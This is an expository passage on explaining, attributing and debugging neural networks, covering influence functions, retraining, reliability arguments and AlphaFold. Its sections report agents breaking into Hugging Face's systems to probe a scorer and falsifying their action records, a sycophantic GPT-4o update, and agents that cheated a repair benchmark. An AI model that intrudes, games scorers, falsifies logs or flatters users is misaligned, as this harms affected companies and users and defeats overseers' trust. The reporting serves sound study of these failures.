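Oh and Jin's argument applies to claims about causes and mechanisms. Freiesleben and colleagues can accept it, because they use property descriptors only to learn about associations, which a sufficiently accurate model captures. Oh and Jin also agree that an explanation can suggest how a phenomenon *might* work, if other knowledge or evidence supports the suggestion. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. The defence requires new tests before an explanation counts as knowledge, and the later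 paper explains why those tests must use evidence from outside the model.

Boge and Mosig are more specific about the tests. An explanation based on a network should make a prediction that its rivals do not. They use a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, in which $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ a piece of evidence:

$$\mathcal{E}(E,H) = \frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)}$$

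The score for how well a hypothesis explains the evidence runs from $-1$, if it would perfectly explain the absence of the evidence, to 1, if it perfectly explains the evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks an X-ray network is equally likely to rely on markers or on lungs. High accuracy at the original hospitals is equally probable either way, so both hypotheses score 0. If swapping the markers has a 90% chance of changing the output when the network relies on markers and a 10% chance when it relies on lungs, then a change in output gives the marker hypothesis a score of 0.8 and the lung hypothesis a score of $-0.8$.

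The history of scurvy shows why an explanation matters even when people have a remedy. In the eighteenth century, the British naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease. But for more than a hundred years, the remedy sometimes failed for no apparent reason. The navy had replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, and people had boiled the juice or stored it in copper. These failures were evidence against the idea that any citrus juice would work. They made sense once scientists had identified vitamin C, because fresh lemons contain enough of it and the substitutes did not. Similarly, users of a network that predicts well without an explanation may not know which changes will make it fail.

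### Inferring an agent's motive

An *agent* built on a language model carries out a task in many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. Unlike an image classifier, it often writes out its reasoning as it works, in a *chain of thought*, so investigators can compare what it did with the reasons it wrote down.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

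The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, more than to steal solutions. "Motive" here can mean just the goal that best explains what the agents did. The investigators had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The AI systems labelled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts. At least 86 agents must have had both labels, so we can't tell from these numbers alone which motive mattered more. METR also did not check the labels carefully.

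Other evidence supports the conclusion better. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents had recognized this. They had also already found a way to produce the answers the scorer expected, so they had little reason to steal them. They kept going because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check. Investigators would have struggled to discover this false belief from the agents' actions alone. Geneticists had to find the same kind of hidden assumption in the case of the yellow mice.

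The records were not fully reliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified, although the cases METR found were small tests. There was also far too much text for people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents sometimes made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying.

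The written reasoning is worth taking seriously. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on it for hard tasks, and that their design makes long step-by-step reasoning impossible without it. An agent therefore has to write down at least part of a complicated plan. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while trying to falsify the records of their actions.

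But a model may not need a long chain of reasoning to decide whether to join in. It could have a tendency from training to do what other agents ask, and then write a plausible reason that had little effect on the decision. Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does, for instance by rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable. The text may also be ambiguous, and METR's investigators were unsure what some passages meant.

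One could test a stated reason by deleting it from the chain of thought, letting the agent continue from that point many times, and counting how often it still joins the attack. If it joins about as often as it does with the reason left in, the reason probably had little influence, unless the agent writes it again. METR could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident.

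A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with each other in some situations. This might explain why they followed one another's requests, but the investigation did not cover how training caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

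## Tracing errors to training data and training choices

Nobody knows what a given weight in the grade network should be, but anyone with access to the school's records can check a grade in the training data. People also chose the network's layers and the loss that training minimizes. When the network makes a mistake, they can therefore look for the cause in the training data and in those choices instead of searching for a wrong weight.

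### What one example contributed

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, train the network again and compare the two networks. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats this as the gold standard for *training data attribution*, which means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output. With a million examples, however, it would take a million extra training runs. *Influence functions* estimate the effect without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The formula is

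$$\mathcal{I} = -\nabla L(\text{test})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\text{train})$$

It gives the rate at which the loss on a test case would change if training put slightly more weight on one training example. It is easiest to read from right to left:

- **$\nabla L(\text{train})$** is the gradient of the loss on the training example. Once training has settled, the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so this term is one example's pull on the weights, which the others balance.
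- **$H$**, the *Hessian*, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse turns the pull into a movement, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply.
- **$\nabla L(\text{test})$** turns that movement into a change in the loss on the test case.
- **The minus sign** is there because training moves weights against the gradient.

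A negative result means the example helps with the test case. Each of the $n$ examples has $1/n$ of the total weight, so multiplying the result by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of removing that example.

Suppose a model predicts the same grade for everyone, and the three students in its training data got 2, 4 and 12. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their mean, 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the third student is $6 - 12 = -6$ and $H$ is 1. We want the change in the prediction itself, so we replace the test gradient with 1. The influence is 6, so the estimated change from removing the student is $-6/3 = -2$. The actual change is $-3$, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

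The formula measures the effect of a tiny change in the student's weight and extrapolates to zero at the same rate, but the effect grows as the weight falls. Counting the third student as half a student lowers the mean by 1.2, from 6 to 4.8, and removing the other half lowers it by another 1.8.

For a mean of three numbers, the estimate is always two thirds of the real change, so it falls short by one point for the student with 12 and by a third of a point for the student with 4. With a thousand students, the estimate would be almost exact for everyone.

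The error can be much larger if an example has unusual inputs. Suppose a straight line through the origin predicts how many points students gain from weekly hours of tutoring. Two students had one hour and gained 1 point each, and a third had four hours and gained 13. The best-fitting line has a slope of 3 points per hour. Removing the third student would lower the slope to 1, a change of $-2$, but the influence estimate is only $-0.22$. The estimate is too small because the third student has pulled the line so close to their own result that the prediction for them is off by only one point, which leaves a small gradient.

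This complicates diagnosis because a network may fit a mislabelled example exactly. The example's gradient is then zero, and so is its estimated influence, even if removing the example would change other predictions.

### Scaling up to language models

In a neural network, $H$ often has no inverse. For example, the network with two weights and a target of 3 fits the target equally well with weights of 3 and 1 or of 1.5 and 2. The loss is therefore flat along a path through these pairs, and the formula would let the weights move along it without limit. Researchers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$, which keeps the weights near their trained values. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite evidence that such fixes change what the formula estimates, so that it no longer predicts the result of retraining without the example. The formula also assumes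 that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but people usually stop training before then.

The size of gradients is another obstacle. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, calculate that the gradient for a single training example takes up 16 gigabytes in a model with 8 billion parameters. A million examples would need 16 petabytes. Their method keeps only certain combinations of the gradient's entries and stores little more than the sign of each. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it needed less than 16 kilobytes per example, and its influence scores matched the uncompressed ranking of examples about as well as those of rival methods that used over 100 times the storage. But Heo and colleagues checked their scores against retraining only on GPT-2, so on the larger models the compressed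 scores could closely match uncompressed scores that are themselves wrong.

Researchers usually test influence estimates against retraining with the *linear datamodeling score*. As *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains, they train many models on random subsets of the data and check how well the influence scores predict the models' outputs. The score is a rank correlation, so it measures only whether the predictions are in the right order. For the three students, leaving out the 2, the 4 or the 12 gives a mean of 8, 7 or 3, while the influence estimates are 7.33, 6.67 and 4. The score is 1, the maximum, because the estimates are in the right order, even though all three are wrong.

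Attribution methods can score far lower on language models, even on this forgiving test. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports fine-tuning a model with 14 million parameters 100 times, each time on a random half of the data. The paper's method, a variant that avoids calculating $H$, scored 0.11 with the best settings found in a wide search.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead calculates the derivative through every step of the training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), calculating one such derivative takes about as much compute as the training itself, but the derivative predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data almost perfectly. It is still a derivative, so it would also give $-2$ for the three students.

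To get this accuracy, the method holds the starting weights and the order of the data fixed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) points out that a score therefore describes only the run on which it was calculated, and that the ranking may differ for another random seed. People who want to know why a particular network failed need a score for the run that produced it. But if an example ranks first in one run and five-hundredth in the next, its rank is poor evidence that anything is wrong with the example.

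### Do the top-ranked examples matter?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training pairs of small GPT-2-type language models. They trained one model in each pair on a full collection of text and the other on the same text without the sentences that showed a certain property, such as containing a reflexive word like "himself". If only the first model then prefers "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it probably learned this from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

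Of the three versions of the influence function compared, the one without the Hessian did worst throughout. In the models trained on the most text, when the best version was tested on sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of its ten top-ranked sentences showed the same grammatical pattern. The figure was at most 51% for two other grammatical patterns and only 30% for reflexives. A standard word-matching search formula found the reflexive sentences every time.

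Many of the other top-ranked sentences were less directly relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links "boy" to a masculine word.

Facts were harder to trace. For facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland", only 19% of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned both halves of the fact (here, Warsaw and Poland), while 66% mentioned just one. The method gives extra weight to very short sentences, which may partly explain this, but the models also seem to learn facts from many indirect sources. Of the facts for which its training text contained reasonable evidence, the full Wikipedia model got about 660 right. The second model was trained without the sentences that the researchers could find mentioning both halves of these facts, and it still got about 400 right. The researchers trained only one pair of models for each amount of text, so chance may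 account for some of the difference.

These results support a common objection to influence functions, that influence is often spread over many examples. If a hundred articles give the same wrong birthplace for someone, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero even though together they are the whole cause of the error. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that such redundancy makes attribution methods perform worse.

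It can help to trace a kind of behaviour to a group of training examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on any behaviour expressible as a differentiable function of the weights, instead of on the loss for one answer. For example, an analyst could look for the training data that increased the activation of the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a real fault to training data using activations instead of influence functions. OLMo 2 had become more likely to comply with harmful requests if the prompt also contained a distractor. The fault came from *preference data*, in which each example is a pair of answers with a label for the better one. Filtering out the examples the method identified reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. Removing all data from the models that had written the problematic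 answers reduced it by 85%. These interventions are much better evidence of the fault's source than a ranking of examples. The broadest removal worked best, which also suggests that the method had found only some of the responsible examples.

### Changing one training choice at a time

People choose more than the training data when they build a model. In *iNNspector*, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) define debugging a deep learning model as finding and fixing errors in its architecture, behaviour or training data. They note that, unlike in ordinary software, an error often has no definite connection to its source. One can look for a connection by *controlled retraining*, which means retraining the model with one choice changed at a time, such as the image size in the melanoma example.

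Tracing an error to a training choice can be slow if nobody has a good idea of what to change. Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018), in *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, describe a forecasting project with a national weather agency. An autoencoder compressed the weather data, but the data it reconstructed had very poor resolution. The developers tried several hundred experiments with different networks over two weeks before they found the cause. A *pooling* step, which merges neighbouring values to make the data smaller, was merging too many of them before the data reached the encoder.

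If four neighbouring places have temperatures of 10, 14, 20 and 24 degrees, averaging them in pairs gives 12 and 22, while averaging all four gives 17. Four places at 17 degrees would also average 17, so no later layer could separate the two cases, however long it trained. The developers could have tested for this without retraining by feeding in two such inputs and checking after which step the activations became identical. Pooling is easier to check than a weight because people know what it is supposed to do and can work out what information it will discard.

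In another of the projects, which valued property for Swedish banks, someone tidying up the code accidentally switched on a setting that shuffles the training data. Performance dropped significantly, and finding the cause took several days. If a working version and a broken one differ by 32 changes and only one is at fault, developers can find it in five rounds. In each round, they undo half of the changes still under suspicion, retrain, and see which half contains the fault. This method does not work if the fault appears only when several changes occur together.

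### The flattering GPT-4o

Something like that may have happened at OpenAI. In April 2025, a GPT-4o update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a combination of *reward signals* scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says users can prefer agreeable replies, which likely made the problem worse. It also saw cases in which memory increased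 sycophancy, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

OpenAI tests such changes independently before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. In an invented example of how that can go wrong, the primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.9 and a flattering one at 0.6. Three new signals, each with 15% of the total weight, score the honest reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9.

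| New signals | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Any one | 0.84 | 0.645 |
| Any two | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.735 |

The honest reply wins until the third signal is added. Removing any one of the three signals would then fix the problem, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it.

OpenAI's evidence for its explanation is limited. Going back to the previous version restored more balanced replies, which shows that the cause was somewhere in the update. OpenAI is more tentative about the role of particular changes, calling its claims an "early assessment" and saying that each change "may have played a part". It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, or with one change left out at a time.

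OpenAI is more certain about why it missed the problem. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions.

OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then withdrew the update over about a day. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to let some users try updates early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to refine its training techniques. Most of these measures would help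 OpenAI catch a sycophantic model regardless of what caused the sycophancy.

### Repairs by automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to repair ten failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers did the work at Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model.

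| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in a disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
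| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. Agents could build on each other's results. The rules forbade them to use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

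The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result each method closed. A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test has closed half of the gap. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this score over three to five tests. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%.

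Most of the remedies trained the model further on examples of better behaviour. Of the methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and of those against power seeking, 95% used preference data. The methods against jailbreaks combined safety training with an edit to the internal direction that controls refusals.

The top-scoring method for each failure also improved on the original model in a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then ran two more checks on one leading method per failure. These methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and almost always reduced the failure in open-ended conversations where another AI system tried to provoke it.

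The repairs made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The headline result understates this loss because a method failed the check on general abilities only if the drop was clearly larger than chance could explain, which meant roughly 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck.

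The study shows that the repairs work on these measures, but not what caused the failures. The agents read about possible causes, but their score depended only on the model's behaviour after the repair. Training a model on answers that don't flatter will reduce flattery whether the flattery came from thumbs-up clicks, flattering text on the internet or something else. To find the cause, someone would have to repeat the original training without the suspected data or training signal.

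The tests on unseen cases help predict failures, but only up to a point. Chen and colleagues chose unseen tests that involve the same mechanism. They distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because it is told to, and they do not expect a repair for one to work for the other. They also need an existing test for each failure, and OpenAI's release process had no such test when it launched its update.

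### Training choices as parts

The second premise of the argument against learning from a network's errors was that each part of a model must correspond to an identifiable claim. Training choices often meet this requirement even though weights do not. Anyone who trains the grade network on a 4 accepts that the student got a 4. When OpenAI rewarded thumbs-up clicks, it accepted that users click thumbs-up on replies that are good for them. The forecasters who pooled the temperatures accepted that small-scale detail did not matter. People can test each of these claims separately, so they can do for training what Reiter's method does for a circuit.

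The parts may have to be quite large, however. In the boat example, every photograph has the correct label, and the mistake lies in treating the whole collection as a fair sample of boats. An influence score for each photograph would not reveal this, but someone who knows that boats also sit on trailers could notice it by looking at the collection.

Many of the false claims that people find this way are also not about the target. The forecasters learned something about their network from pooling, but little about the weather. The sycophantic update was more informative, since it gave OpenAI reason to doubt that approval is a good measure of what helps people. The grade network could be too. Suppose that it predicts badly for girls in rural schools, but that the error disappears across several random seeds whenever the researcher leaves one large city school out of the training data. She then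 has evidence that grades depend on something different at that school, and she can go there to find out what.

Her test takes a few minutes of computing, but for a large language model it could take weeks and require data that the developer has never published. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* could confirm its diagnosis on OLMo 2 because the model's developers had released its training data and intermediate versions. Such tests could be extended to other models only if their developers released the same materials.

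## Using a model whose errors have not been traced

Most people who use a network cannot retrain it or see its training data, so they have little chance of tracing its errors. They can still check its outputs and restrict what they use it for. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that people can manage the risks of machine learning's unsolved problems without solving them, and so without making the systems transparent.

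### Checking what a network suggests

Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery*, in which people come up with ideas, from the *context of justification*, in which they give reasons for accepting them. Duede argues that a network's opacity matters mainly when people treat its outputs as findings. If an output only suggests where to look, the evidence for the final claim comes from elsewhere.

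One of his two cases is the knot network, whose accuracy had persuaded mathematicians that a knot's geometry is connected with its signature. To find out how, they measured how strongly the network's loss depended on each geometric input, and three inputs stood out. From these they defined a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured how it relates to the signature. They then constructed unusual knots that violated the conjecture, and revised it into a theorem that they could prove:

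$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the signature of the knot $K$, $c$ is a constant, $\text{vol}$ is the volume of the space around the knot, and $\text{inj}$ is roughly the width of that space at its narrowest point. According to the theorem, twice the signature stays close to the slope unless this space is very large or very narrow somewhere.

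The mathematicians learned from the knots, without examining any weights, that their first conjecture was wrong. A misleading network could have wasted their time, but they still would have been unable to prove a false conjecture.

Duede's other case concerns aftershocks, whose locations geophysicists could not predict well. Researchers divided the ground into tiles and trained a network to predict which tiles would have an aftershock in the year after a large earthquake. They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that a tile with an aftershock gets a higher score than a tile without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the best theory reached 0.583, and the network reached 0.85.

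The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities. Three measures of stress, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Duede argues that scientists can justify a theory based on these measures without mentioning the network, because the theory fits basic physics, helps to explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory did.

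The last of these reasons offers the most protection against the network's errors. A quantity that explains the network's predictions may not explain aftershocks. If the network had relied on some quirk in the earthquake records, the researchers might have found quantities that matched the quirk. Testing the new theory on other earthquakes would reveal this mistake, as long as their records don't share the quirk.

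Outside checks catch errors only in the outputs that people test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chemical compounds would work as a drug. A network recommends 200 compounds, of which 60 work. Laboratory tests of those 200 will identify the 140 bad recommendations, but not the 40 good compounds that the network passed over. To estimate how many it missed, chemists would have to test some of the rejected compounds, and a random sample of 500 would contain only about two that work.

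### Why a good record is not enough

When no outside check is available, people may trust a network because it has been right so far. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, calls this a "brute inductive" justification and argues that it is not enough. Deep learning's overall track record is unknown because nobody has counted the failed attempts, and even a complete count would reveal little about any particular network.

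A network's own record on held-out data is more relevant, but networks with the same record can behave differently in use, as the two networks for the staircase lamp do. The record can also miss rare, costly errors. Suppose a flood-forecasting network's ordinary errors cost about €1,000 a day, but on one day in 10,000 it misses a flood that costs €100 million. Its errors cost about €11,000 a day on average. A test on 1,000 days has a 90% chance of including no such flood, and the estimated cost would then be only about €1,000 a day.

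Scientists can often work out where a conventional model will fail before seeing it fail. The student with the pendulum knows that her formula gets less accurate for wide swings, even if she has only tried narrow ones, because she knows what the formula leaves out. Duede thinks opacity usually prevents this kind of reasoning about networks.

Duede also denies that scientists can trust networks for the reasons they trust their instruments. A mercury thermometer works through a physical process that people understand, and a simulation follows a procedure based on theory, but neither is true of a network's predictions. He rejects the comparison with human experts as well. He still thinks scientists can have good reasons to rely on networks, but argues that these reasons are of a new kind.

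### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), propose a broader basis for trust called *computational reliabilism*. They developed it for computer simulations, which are opaque too. On their account, researchers are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Researchers don't need to retrace the process, but they need reasons to think it reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

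*Verification* checks that a program correctly solves the equations of the underlying model, and *validation* checks that its results match measurements closely enough for the intended use. Durán and Formanek consider these methods stronger than expert knowledge because they are based on mathematics, while an expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic. Verification offers less for a network, because programmers can check that the software multiplies the weights correctly, but there are no equations about skin or convection that the weights are supposed to solve. That leaves validation, and Duede's objections to relying on a record apply to it.

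*Robustness analysis* compares models built on different assumptions. If they give the same result, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Durán and Formanek describe how Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One simulated individual people and their contacts, and the other simulated whole populations connected by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but the share of people affected was 5% to 10% higher in the second. The researchers traced this difference to the second simulation's assumption that people within a population mix evenly.

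This works less well for networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Ten networks trained on the same X-rays might all rely on the hospitals' markers, and then their agreement would not be evidence about disease. The models have to differ in whatever might be wrong, which in this case is the data.

The sources of trust need their own support. If someone simulates Schelling's model of segregation with a faulty random number generator, the results are unreliable even when the model is sound. Researchers therefore need a chain of reliable processes, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where it ends.

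*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone does not justify belief. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on over 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. Its AUC was 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. They took this as evidence that overfitting did not explain the original result.

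But a network that had picked up a difference in how the two groups' photos were taken would pass the same test, since random labels would hide that difference too. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out such differences. Durán goes further and argues that a network's score for separating two sets of photos does not support the belief that someone is a criminal because of their face. That belief would need support from outside the network, and on his account the lack of such support counts against the classifier's reliability.

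Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, acknowledge that computational reliabilism does not specify how its sources of trust combine, or for what range of cases a model is reliable. This is a serious gap, because a general verdict that the 2018 convection network was "reliable" would have misled its users about how it performed in a warmer climate.

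Two recent papers partly address this. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* treats the boundaries of reliability as separate from performance. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) emphasizes institutions that let people contest, audit and correct judgements of reliability over time, for instance through stress tests and public debate. Such institutions can withdraw a network that has stopped working, but setting the boundaries of its reliability in advance still requires knowing what its success depends on.

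### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold2 estimates its own errors. Along with a protein's shape, it outputs a score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The score predicts how well the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match a structure determined by experiment. The match is measured as the average of four percentages, which are the shares of distances that are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If they are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the result is about 84.

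A score of 84 therefore does not mean that the structure has an 84% chance of being right. High scores throughout a protein also do not guarantee the right overall shape, because each score covers only the area immediately around one amino acid. A protein with two rigid halves could score well everywhere even if AlphaFold had placed the halves at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold reports a separate estimate of such errors.

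How often confident predictions disagree with experiment depends on how large a difference counts as disagreement, and on which proteins people check. Experimental structures are easiest to obtain for proteins that hold a stable shape, so a success rate based on those proteins may overstate the model's accuracy on others.

People know something about where AlphaFold is likely to fail. Buijsman and Durán quote Skolnick and colleagues, who attribute its success to the library of known structures being essentially complete for single protein domains (the compact units that make up proteins). New domains therefore rarely differ much from the training data. Buijsman and Durán add that AlphaFold has problems with proteins that can fold in more than one way. They also quote Perrakis and Sixma's example of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. AlphaFold accurately predicts the shape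 of a single haemoglobin chain, but in nature that shape never exists without heme, the iron-containing group that AlphaFold leaves out. Both explanations draw on knowledge of proteins and the training data, without interpreting the model's weights.

Structural biologists often use a prediction as a first guess when they interpret X-ray data from a protein crystal, then rebuild the parts that do not fit. For them, AlphaFold belongs to the context of discovery, so *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* lists protein folding among the uses in which reliability depends on an independent check. Duede instead cites AlphaFold as an example of people treating outputs as findings. Both descriptions can be right, because a biologist who instead designs a drug around a predicted structure without testing it relies on the prediction and its confidence score. The same network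 produces the structure and the score, so whatever caused an error in the structure may also have made the score wrong.

### Can anyone estimate a network's reliability?

Luigi Scorzato, the author of *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, doubts that statistics can settle how reliable a network is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Data alone never determine how well a model will predict new cases, so every error estimate needs further assumptions.
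2. To decide which assumptions are acceptable, scientists compare the model with a class of serious alternatives.
3. They can define this class properly only if the models' assumptions are simple enough to state and compare.
4. A network's assumptions are extremely complex, because its predictions may depend on its starting weights, its training data and other details, and nobody knows which of these can be ignored.
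5. So error estimates for networks are less plausible than those for conventional models.

The first premise is hard to dispute. A flexible enough network can fit all past data and still give any prediction for tomorrow. Conventional models face the same problem, and Scorzato points out that Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before anyone discovered their limits.

The second and third premises are too strong for some ordinary uses. Suppose a clinic randomly selects 400 of its patients every month, and doctors check the network's diagnosis of each one. If 20 diagnoses are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3% to 7%. This estimate applies to next month only if next month's patients resemble this month's. The clinic doesn't need to assume anything about the network's weights or list rival models.

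As Scorzato could point out, the patients may change in ways nobody foresees, but the next monthly check would probably reveal a large change. He also grants that people needn't assess a network's reliability if they can check its outputs independently. His argument is therefore strongest where checks come too late or are impossible, as with a system that must react within a fraction of a second or a forecast for a much warmer climate.

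One objection to the fourth premise is that complexity depends on the language used. An image classifier becomes very simple if we describe each image by a single number, the network's output, and call the image a cat if that number is below one half. Scorzato rules this out by requiring that a model's basic quantities be measurable. Nobody could measure this number by looking at the image, because some changes too small for people to see can move it from almost certainly "cat" to almost certainly "dog".

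The fourth premise also depends on what people currently know. Scorzato compares training with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of random sampling methods. Researchers often can't prove that these methods will settle on a stable answer, but they have dependable rules of thumb for telling when a run has done so. If similar rules existed for training networks, Scorzato would count only the rules as assumptions, not every starting weight. Finding them would require a lot of retraining, and he suspects that flexible models may unavoidably be sensitive to details.

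His second conclusion is about scientific progress. A simple model has few things to change, so it is easier to tell from its failures what is wrong with it. With a network, some adjustment will usually improve the score, but it is hard to tell what the adjustment has made worse. This seems right when people use a network on its own. The researchers who turned a cloud-cover network into a formula with ten parameters avoided the problem, and Scorzato similarly recommends using networks to find measurable features for simpler models.

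### What limits understanding

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a network to the phenomenon it models, does more than opacity to prevent people from understanding the world with it. If a climate model has to calculate factorials (such as $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$), its users don't need to know which procedure it uses, as long as the answers are right.

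She compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- **Melanoma:** one network recognizes skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so link uncertainty is low.
- **Medical records:** a network called "deep patient" predicts diseases from patients' records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had a test reveals little. The network may therefore partly track doctors' decisions instead of disease.
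- **Sexual orientation:** a network guesses people's orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs per person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also tracked grooming and photographic conventions, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

The networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of understanding, so Sullivan concludes that the difference comes from the evidence for the link.

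The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that the link matters but reply that opacity matters too. They argue that comparing three equally opaque networks cannot rule out that a less opaque one would be better. They also find the factorial example misleading because one short rule gives the factorial of any whole number, but nobody has such a rule for recognizing handwritten digits. There are about $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard dataset has labels for 70,000 images.

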